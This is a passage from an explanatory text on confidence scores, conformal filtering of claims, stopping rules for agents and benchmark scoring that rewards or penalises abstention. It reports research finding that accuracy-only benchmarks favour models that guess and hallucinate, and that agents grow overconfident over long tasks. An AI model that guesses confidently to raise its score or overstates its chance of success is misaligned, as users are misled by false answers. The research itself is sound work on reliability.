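The choice matters because small chances of error add up. If a response makes 20 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is

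0.99²⁰ = 0.82.

With a threshold of 0.90, scoring each claim separately would let all 20 claims through, while scoring the response as a whole would withhold all of them. Scoring claims limits how many claims are wrong, while scoring whole responses limits how many responses contain an error. For the whole response to be 95% likely to be right, each claim would have to be 99.7% likely to be right.

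The claims in a response are seldom independent. If a model has confused two people with the same name, many of its claims about them will be wrong together. If each of 20 claims has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right ranges from 80%, if no response contains two errors, to 99%, if the errors always occur together. Multiplying the scores of separate claims can therefore make a response look less reliable than it is.

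### Deleting the doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method that deletes uncertain claims and keeps the rest:

1. A language model writes a response.
2. The model splits the response into separate claims.
3. The software scores each claim. One score comes from generating five more responses to the same question and counting how many of them contain the claim.
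4. The software deletes every claim that scores below a cut-off.
5. The model joins the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose a response makes four independent claims, with the four confidence levels from the running example. If the scores are calibrated, raising the cut-off has this effect:

| Lowest score kept | Claims kept | Chance that all of them are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 | 18% |
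| 0.60 | 3 | 46% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 76% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 95% |

Real scores are rarely this well calibrated, so the method sets the cut-off using a calibration set of n responses in which a person has marked every claim as right or wrong. For each response, the software finds the safe cut-off, which is the lowest cut-off such that it and all higher ones remove every wrong claim. It then sorts the n safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable share of responses with an error and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

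With 50 responses and α = 0.20, this is the 41st. If the new question resembles the old ones, its own safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the order. The chance that the chosen cut-off is high enough is therefore 41/51, or 80.4%. In general,

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is right) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and assumes that the model adds no new claims when it combines the old ones. The upper limit also requires that no two safe cut-offs are equal.

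Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. The figures are approximate:

| Questions | Responses without an error, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google searches | 75% | 90% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the software deleted his date and place of birth and some award nominations, but kept the details about his newspaper, books and teaching. The results come from few responses, and the share of responses without an error had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across different splits of the data.

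*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) points out that deleting claims doesn't help when an answer makes only one. If the software deletes "Canberra", nothing is left, so the filter can only accept or reject the whole answer. To keep some of the information, the software would have to make the claim less specific, for example by replacing "Canberra" with "a city in south-eastern Australia".

### What the reader loses

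An empty response counts as right under the guarantee because it contains no wrong claims. Suppose the target is 90%, and the software deletes every claim in 40 of 100 responses. If ten of the other 60 contain an error, the method has met its target, but 17% of the non-empty responses are wrong. Conformal risk control has the same gap between errors per question asked and errors per answer shown.

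Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied systems that give the model a reference text to answer from. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, they found that empty or uninformative responses were a problem at strict targets. They recommend reporting how many responses still contain a claim, how many of those are free of errors, and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the question. The guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the calibration questions or when the researchers added distracting material.

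They found that small classifiers that check whether the reference text supports a claim did as well as confidence scores from large language models, or better. The classifiers used less than a hundredth of the computation, which makes them useful to a developer with a small budget.

Deleting claims can also ruin an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model solves a problem about points on a straight line by working out the slope in two ways and setting the two expressions equal. The claim filter deleted the second expression but kept the line that began "Setting these equal". Every remaining line was true, but a reader could no longer follow the solution.

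Their method uses GPT-4o to draw a graph showing which steps depend on which. The software keeps a step only together with all the steps it depends on. The calibration uses a stricter definition of a correct response, in which each step must follow from the question, known facts and the steps before it. On mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered solutions met this definition, and the software kept close to 80% of the steps. The original filter missed its targets under the same definition.

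The filtered solutions were easier to follow but no more complete. With a 10% error target, 64% of the error-free solutions still contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. But they were a better starting point for a second attempt. When the researchers gave GPT the filtered steps and asked it to fill in the gaps, these were its error rates:

| Acceptable error rate in filtering | No filtered steps | Steps from the original filter | Steps from the graph method |
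|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 28% | 19% | 14% |

The graph method suits reasoning better than lists of facts. When the researchers tried it on biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained cycles, because a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their job. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions.

### Choosing among whole responses

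A developer can avoid these gaps by accepting or rejecting the response as a whole. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, do this with the score

s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K,

where K is the number of claims and s_i is the estimated chance that claim i is right if all the earlier claims are. With perfect estimates, the product would be the chance that the whole response is right, even if the claims depend on each other. The estimates in practice come from another language model and are far from perfect, so the method again uses a calibration set to choose the threshold.

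The software generates 20 responses to a question, discards those below the threshold and picks one of the rest at random. It also includes "I don't know" in the draw. If m of the 20 responses pass, the chance of abstention is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × m/20).

The method abstains 31% of the time if five responses pass and always abstains if none do. Unlike the claim filter, it can replace a poor response with a better one, but it abstains 10% of the time even when all the responses pass.

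Emmenegger and colleagues compared this whole-response method with claim filtering, using responses from Llama 3.3 70B. On mathematics problems, the claim filter produced many incomplete solutions once the target reached 60% error-free responses. With the whole-response method, the solutions shown became more complete as the target rose, because the method answered the problems the model could solve and abstained on the others.

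The whole-response method produced more complete and helpful biographies than the claim filter, but it abstained more often. When the average included abstentions, the claim filter did better, because the judge, GPT-5.4, rated a heavily cut biography above none. It is uncertain whether human readers would agree. The results still suggest that it is reasonable to use claim filtering for collections of facts and a whole-response gate for arguments whose parts depend on each other.

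### Weak points in a chain of reasoning

Research on long outputs often uses "local" for part of one output and "global" for the whole output. Measures of either kind, such as the lowest or the average confidence in a response, can serve as a local score in the sense used so far.

Averaging confidence over a long output can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a reasoning model writes two solutions, each in ten stretches of equal length. The first has a confidence of 12 in nine stretches and 4 in the other, and the second has 11 throughout. The first solution has the higher average, 11.2 against 11, even though it contains a weak stretch and a single bad step can make the final answer wrong.

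Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore look for the weakest part. Their method, DeepConf, starts with a confidence value for each position in the text:

C_i = −(1/k) × [log P_i(1) + … + log P_i(k)],

where P_i(1) to P_i(k) are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. The value is high when one token is much more likely than the others, because the logarithms of very small probabilities are large negative numbers. With k = 2, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give a confidence of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. These values are not probabilities of being right, so a developer can't derive a threshold for them from the cost of an error.

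DeepConf then averages C_i over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. The researchers tried several ways to turn the results into one score for a chain of reasoning:

- *Average confidence* is the mean over all tokens.
- *Bottom 10% confidence* is the mean of the lowest tenth of the windows.
- *Lowest group confidence* is the value of the single lowest window.
- *Tail confidence* is the mean over the last 2,048 tokens.

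The software generates up to 512 chains of reasoning for a problem, keeps the most confident 10% or 90%, and chooses the answer by a vote among them, weighted by confidence. Unlike the gate described earlier, this threshold discards attempts instead of answers, and the user always gets an answer. The threshold is also relative, so some chains pass even if the model cannot solve the problem.

The results below are for two mathematics competitions and use tail confidence:

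| Model and competition | One attempt | Majority vote of 512 | Vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Keeping only the top 10% helped in most tests but can lower accuracy when the most confident chains share an error, as in the last row. Keeping 90% was safer and rarely changed the result by much. The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, and the drop in the last row is little more than that. These results also don't show how much of the gain comes from looking at weak stretches, because the tests used average confidence only to weight votes, not to discard chains.

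#### Stopping weak chains early

Average confidence is available only when a chain is complete, but software can check the confidence of the current window at any time. In the faster version of DeepConf, the model first completes 16 chains. To keep the top 10%, the software finds the lowest window confidence in each chain and sets the threshold near the 90th percentile of those values. It then stops any new chain as soon as a window falls below the threshold. It generates no more chains once one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote.

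For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this used 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote of 512 chains and had an accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the vote. Across the mathematics tests, the strict version cut token use by between 44% and 85%, and its accuracy ranged from about one point below the majority vote's to eight points above it. Part of the reduction comes from ending the vote early on easy problems, not from stopping chains halfway.

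#### Smaller gains with fewer attempts

In May 2026, Liu, Liu and Ran reported much smaller gains with 128 chains per question in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They also trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a chain was right from its last 2,048 confidence values, without the question or the text as input. Each test set had 300 questions.

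| Method | School arithmetic | Harder mathematics | Science and mathematics exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Tail confidence, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Tail confidence, top 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

Keeping only the top 10% of chains lowered accuracy on all three sets, with 21 fewer right answers out of 300 on the exam questions. It left about 13 chains for the vote, compared with 51 in the DeepConf experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest that strict filtering did worse because so few chains remained. But they also used different questions and a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so the number of chains may not be the only cause. NeuralConf answered at most about two more questions correctly in each set than a majority vote did.

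Their other analyses support the idea behind tail confidence. Windows near the end of a chain generally distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than earlier windows did. This limits early stopping, because the most useful evidence comes after most of the chain has been generated.

### Combining token confidence with the whole response

*Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, June 2026) combines a local and a global measure in one score. The local measure, u, uses the tokens where the model was least certain. At each of these positions, it multiplies the entropy of the most likely candidate tokens by a factor that is larger when the model's raw scores for those candidates are low. It then averages the results.

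The global part, S, measures how widely the model's hidden states spread out as it writes. The idea is that the states stay close to a few directions when a model recalls a fact it has learned well, and wander when it makes something up. If q_i is the share of their total size that lies along direction i, and T is the number of tokens, then for each layer

S = −log(q₁² + … + q_T²) / log T.

The method averages S over all layers. S is 0 if all the states lie along one direction and 1 if they spread equally over T directions. For a response of 100 tokens spread equally over ten directions, it is 0.5. The final score is

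uncertainty = (1 + S) × u.

Medina and colleagues designed this score to catch wrong answers in which the model was confident of every word. The formula limits how well it can do this, because S is at most 1 and so the global part can at most double the uncertainty. A wrong answer with u = 0.1 would still look safer than a right one with u = 0.3.

The score had an average AUROC of 0.676 across three models and six datasets, only about 0.02 higher than the simpler average log-probability of the tokens, which had 0.655. It did best on trivia, where answers are short, with AUROCs of about 0.82 to 0.83. On long-form text, its AUROC was 0.65 for Fanar 9B, 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.36 for Gemma 3 12B. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance, so choosing which of Gemma's long responses to accept at random would work better than using the score.

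### Confidence during a long task

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using software tools such as a command line. The user usually cares about the final result, but a confidence score can be useful long before the task is finished. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing program. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. The researchers asked the agent for the probability that it would succeed after every call, and again after it submitted its work.

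They expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task. For most models, this didn't happen:

- The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.
- Four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call. They were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off.
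- The AUROC of the Sonnet models rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value.
- Reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models showed this pattern because their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they would eventually solve than on tasks they would fail. This made successes easier to recognise early on, but the difference shrank as confidence kept rising on the tasks they would fail. Working for a long time seems to have raised their confidence whether or not the work was going well. Several Sonnet models did recover when asked to reflect on their finished work.

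If an agent finished before step 70, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to that step, so the AUROC at a late step covers finished tasks as well as running ones. It therefore doesn't measure how well the score works for running tasks alone, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to stop an agent.

### When to stop an agent

The rule for choosing a threshold from costs can be extended to unfinished work. Suppose a success is worth 1 point, a wrong result loses k points and finishing the task would cost r points. If p is the chance of success, continuing is worth more than stopping when

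p − k(1 − p) − r > 0,

which is the same as

p > (k + r) / (1 + k).

With k = 1, the threshold is 0.70 when the remaining work carries a penalty of 0.4 points, and it falls to 0.50 when the work is finished. The formula leaves out work already done because stopping can't recover it. In this example, an agent with a 60% chance of success is therefore not worth starting, but is worth letting finish once most of the work is done.

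The formula assumes that the decision is final. If the software can check again later, it may be worth continuing for a few steps with a lower p, because the next estimate may be better. Consider an invented set of 100 tasks of ten steps each, of which the agent would solve 50. A check after the first step stops 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes. A check after the last step is more accurate and rejects 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes. The net score is the number of solved tasks delivered minus the number of failed ones:

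| Check | Solved tasks delivered | Failed tasks delivered | Steps of work | Net score before the cost of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 45 | 20 | 685 | 25 |
| After step 10 | 45 | 10 | 1,000 | 35 |
| Both | 40.5 | 4 | 685 | 36.5 |

The late check alone wastes 450 steps on the 45 tasks it rejects. The early check saves 315 steps but lets through twice as many failures, so it is the better of the two only if the penalty per step is more than about 0.03 points. Using both gives the best result here, but the last row is calculated as if the checks made independent mistakes. If the agent is overconfident about the same tasks at both points, the second check will add less.

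Checking after every step also raises the chance of stopping an agent that would have succeeded. If each of 70 independent checks has a 1% chance of making this mistake, the agent has only a 0.99⁷⁰ = 49% chance of finishing. Successive estimates are usually similar, so the real chance of a mistaken stop would be smaller, but a threshold that is safe for one check can still be too strict for 70. Emmenegger and colleagues mention recent methods for calibrating agents' stopping rules, including some based on statistical tests designed for repeated checks.

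The experiment by Barkan and colleagues suggests that the threshold should also depend on the step. If confidence rises only because the agent has worked longer, a score of 0.80 after 50 tool calls is weaker evidence of success than the same score after five. A developer can correct for this by recording complete runs, marking which ones succeeded and calibrating the score separately for early, middle and late steps. As with withheld answers, the sample has to include low-confidence runs, so the agent must finish those too.

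When an agent's action can't be undone, the software should score that action and compare the score with a threshold before the agent acts. Rejecting the finished task can't recall an email that the agent has already sent or restore a file that it deleted without a backup. The threshold should reflect the harm from that action.

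## How should a whole model be scored when it may decline to answer?

Most *benchmarks*, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, report the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A model that declines to answer scores badly on this measure. In the running example, a threshold of 0.80 reduces the wrong answers shown from 24 to seven, but it also lowers accuracy over all questions from 76% to 58%. A ranking by accuracy would therefore put the version without a threshold first, even though it shows users more than three times as many wrong answers.

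### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this way of scoring helps to explain why models keep producing *hallucinations*, meaning plausible false statements. Their argument has five steps:

1. Every model lacks some facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has just learned to predict text will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.
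2. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so the best guess has a higher expected score than declining. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing.
4. Developers choose training data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores.
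5. Development therefore favours models that guess. A few extra tests for hallucination won't change this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

Some questions will remain impossible for models to answer, however much models improve, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper. But a model can avoid hallucinating on these questions by abstaining.

The advantage of guessing is a mathematical fact, but the evidence that it shapes real models is less direct, because the researchers examined how benchmarks assign points and didn't train models under different scoring rules. In experiments by Terven and colleagues, however, training a model with a scoring rule that penalised errors made it decline far more often.

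Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring is by looking at ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for "I don't know" and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a guess could still score higher. The survey was small and covered only the most prominent tests. One of the four leaderboards belongs to a larger collection that includes questions whose right answer is "I don't know."

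One of the ten benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error. That doesn't solve the problem, because a model can be perfectly calibrated and still get every question wrong.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much accuracy can hide. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested them on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, first without any instructions about scoring and then with an instruction to always make a best guess:

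| Instructions | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| None | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Always guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Always guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.09 points per error would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so it had been sensible to decline most of those questions.

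### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a *confidence target*, t, to the questions in existing benchmarks. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), the penalty derived earlier for a threshold of t. With a target of 0, the model should always guess, as under ordinary accuracy scoring.

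The 2025 paper suggests targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The penalty of 2 is a mistake, since the paper's own formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. It would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The 2026 paper correctly uses 3.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use or have used them, and earlier versions of the American SAT did too. Kalai and colleagues extend the idea by stating the penalty in the question itself and by putting penalties into the main benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. Their 2026 paper calls questions with stated scoring rules *open-rubric* questions.

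An evaluator can also reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. With a target of 0.75, a right answer could earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which are the scores when errors are penalized, so the two versions reward the same choices.

#### Behavioural calibration

A model has *behavioural calibration* if, for every target, it answers when its chance of being right is above the target and declines when it is below. Unlike ordinary calibration, this doesn't require the model to state a probability. Evaluators can test it by asking the same questions with several targets and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers. If the model in the running example behaved this way, the results would be:

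| Target | Penalty | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy of answers given at the previous target but not at this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76 | 24 | 0 | – |
| 0.50 | 1 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 58 | 7 | 35 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 80% |

The last column can be used to check whether a model withholds the right answers. Answers that it gives at a target of 0.50 but not at 0.75 should be right between 50% and 75% of the time. If only 30% of them were right, the model should have withheld them at 0.50 too. If 90% were right, it was too cautious at 0.75.

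### Do models respond to the stated penalty?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, with and without stated penalties for wrong answers. "Net score" here means the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no instructions | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
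|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the penalty raised every model's net score, most of all for Grok 4. It also changed the ranking, moving Claude from second place to last place. Judging from the figures, Claude declined about a third of the questions when it had no instructions, while the others declined 7% or fewer. Leaving the penalty unstated therefore favoured Claude, because its default rate of declining happened to suit the scoring rule. The test used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so it is better evidence about scoring rules than about which model is best.

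The models generally declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, described earlier, found that models responded even less to the penalty on harder questions. Newer models may respond better to penalties.

Kalai and colleagues also used the four models to test whether scoring rules discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. They tried a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Without stated penalties, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who wanted a high leaderboard rank would have rejected it. With stated penalties, it improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The gain at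 zero is weaker evidence for the remedy, because there the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

### Objections to confidence targets

How much harm an error does depends on the situation. Making up the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but overstating how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. No single penalty suits both. Kalai and colleagues accept this but reply that the penalty can be arbitrary, or even random, as long as it is stated to the model. A good model can then adapt to any penalty, and one model may be the best at all of them. This works for testing whether a model can adjust its caution. But a hospital choosing a model still wouldn't know which penalty to use, so the evaluator still has to publish results for several.

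Real users rarely state a penalty, so a model could follow confidence targets perfectly in a test and still guess too much in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without stated rules are more realistic in this respect and could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. However, evaluators would have to agree on how serious each error is. UtilityBench, which gives every question its own penalty, is an attempt to do this.

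A model may also fail to follow the target. Its score then depends on how often it can answer correctly, how well it estimates its chance of being right and whether it acts on that estimate. An evaluator can partly separate these abilities by applying the threshold outside the model, as described earlier. If this raises the score, the model had useful information that it didn't act on. Both scores are useful because some developers will apply an outside threshold and others will rely on the model to decline by itself.

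Real answers don't always fit into right, wrong or declined. "Probably Canberra, but check" is more useful than "I don't know" and less misleading than a confident error. Leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question can also be the best response. Kalai and colleagues say their three categories are deliberately simple, but using them is still better than scoring every answer as either right or wrong.

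### A benchmark that penalises errors

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adopted a penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Under the scoring rule in the launch announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025), a model gets 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The net score ranges from −100 to 100. A penalty of 1 implies a confidence threshold of 0.50.

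The company argues that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as programming, an attempt is useful even if it may fail. The benchmark therefore applies the penalty only to factual knowledge.

In the first results, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus the highest net score and Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest *hallucination rate* (explained below). All but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

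#### Reading the current results

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, has Claude Fable 5.2 in first place. At its highest setting, the model has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The share of wrong answers follows from these two figures:

wrong answers = 79% − 67% = 12%.

The remaining 9% are questions that the model declined or answered only partly.

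The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

For Fable this is 12/21, or about 57%, which means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. The share of all its answers that were wrong is much smaller. If none of the remaining 9% were partly right answers, the model attempted 91% of the questions, and about 13% of its attempts (12/91) were wrong.

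The published figures are rounded, so the rates calculated from them are uncertain. With an accuracy between 78.5% and 79.5% and a net score between 66.5 and 67.5, the model could have answered 11% to 13% of the questions wrong. The hallucination rate could then be anywhere from 51% to 63%, and the error rate among attempts from 12% to 14%. Partly right answers add less uncertainty. If all of the remaining 9% were partly right, the model would have attempted every question, and 12% of its attempts would have been wrong. The hallucination rate would stay the same, because partly right answers and refusals count the same in its formula.

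In the running example, the hallucination rate also differs greatly from the selective risk:

| Lowest score shown | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (all answers) | 76 | 24 | 0 | 100% | 24.0% | 52 |
| 0.60 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 17.6% | 55 |
| 0.80 | 58 | 7 | 35 | 17% | 10.8% | 51 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 3% | 5.0% | 36 |

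A model that answers everything has a hallucination rate of 100% even if it makes only one error in a thousand questions, while a model that never answers has a rate of 0%. The rate is useful for comparing how often models decline when they don't know something, but it doesn't show how likely an answer is to be wrong.

#### Why scores from the two versions aren't comparable

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy to show differences between models. It also corrected ambiguous or faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, although the models haven't changed.

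Removing easy questions is enough to cause such a drop. If an evaluator removed 20 questions that the model in the running example answers correctly, its accuracy would fall from 76% to 56/80, or 70%, and its net score from 52 to 40. A newer model could therefore score lower on version 1.1 than an older model did on version 1, even if the newer model would answer more questions correctly on the same version.

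### How the penalty changes the ranking

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. None of the three has the highest net score. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would need an accuracy of about 68% to match Fable's 67 points, so the two Gemini models must each have an accuracy of about 68% or lower.

Whether such a cautious model is better than Fable depends on the penalty. The next table compares Fable with two invented models. One has the same hallucination rate as the Gemini models and answers 60% of questions correctly. The other has the same hallucination rate as LFM3-1.7B but answers 10% correctly.

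| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | **79** | **67** | 43 | −29 |
| Cautious model (4%) | 60% | 1.6% | 60 | 58 | **55** | **46** |
| Model that knows little (8%) | 10% | 7.2% | 10 | 3 | −12 | −55 |

Fable scores higher with penalties of 0 and 1, and the cautious model scores higher with penalties of 3 and 9. They tie at a penalty of about 1.8, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.65. A user who acts only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right should therefore prefer the cautious model if they can't filter Fable's answers.

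The third model shows why a low hallucination rate isn't enough. It can't answer most questions, and it declines most of those. It attempts 17.2% of the questions, and 42% of its answers are wrong, compared with about 13% of Fable's.

The table applies every penalty to the same answers. A model told that the penalty was 9 would probably decline more often, so Fable's −29 is probably too low for a system that states the penalty in its instructions.

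#### Combining accuracy and the hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models based on nine tests. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. Abstention therefore counts in a prominent ranking, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. Other tests in the index, such as HLE-Diamond (a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam) and the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, still give no credit for declining.

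Combining accuracy and non-hallucination rate this way can lower a model's score when it gives more right answers. Fable's two rates contribute 0.10 × 79 + 0.05 × 43, or about 10.04 points. If it correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of declining them, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 12/20, or 60%, because it would decline fewer questions. The contribution would fall slightly, to 10.00 points. With the net score, an extra right answer always raises the result.

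### One number or a curve

Any single score for a model that may decline has a threshold built into it. Accuracy implies a threshold of 0 and the AA-Omniscience net score one of 0.50, whatever the user's own costs are. Two models can therefore have the same score and suit very different users. Suppose a second model gets 56 of the 100 questions in the running example right and four wrong, and declines the other 40. Its net score is 52, the same as the original model's when that model shows every answer:

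| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all answers shown | 76 | 52 | 4 | −140 |
| Original, best threshold for each penalty | 76 | 55 | 37 | 20 |
| Second model | 56 | 52 | 44 | 20 |

A user with a penalty of 3 would choose the second model by a wide margin if the original model came without confidence scores. With scores and a suitable threshold, the original model comes much closer, and it ties with the second model at a penalty of 9. The net score of 52 doesn't reflect how the comparison changes with the penalty and the availability of confidence scores.

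A risk-coverage curve suits a model that may decline to answer, because it shows the error rate at every confidence threshold and leaves the choice of threshold to the user. Evaluators can draw one from the model's confidence scores, or approximate one by asking the same questions with several confidence targets. Reducing the curve to the area under it (AURC) loses this benefit, because that average includes thresholds the user would never choose.

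If evaluators have room for only a few numbers, they can publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers at each target. A reader who deducts k points for each wrong answer can then calculate right − k × wrong for each target and compare the models, each at its best-scoring target. An evaluator who now publishes only accuracy would also need to count declined answers separately from wrong ones and run the test several times.
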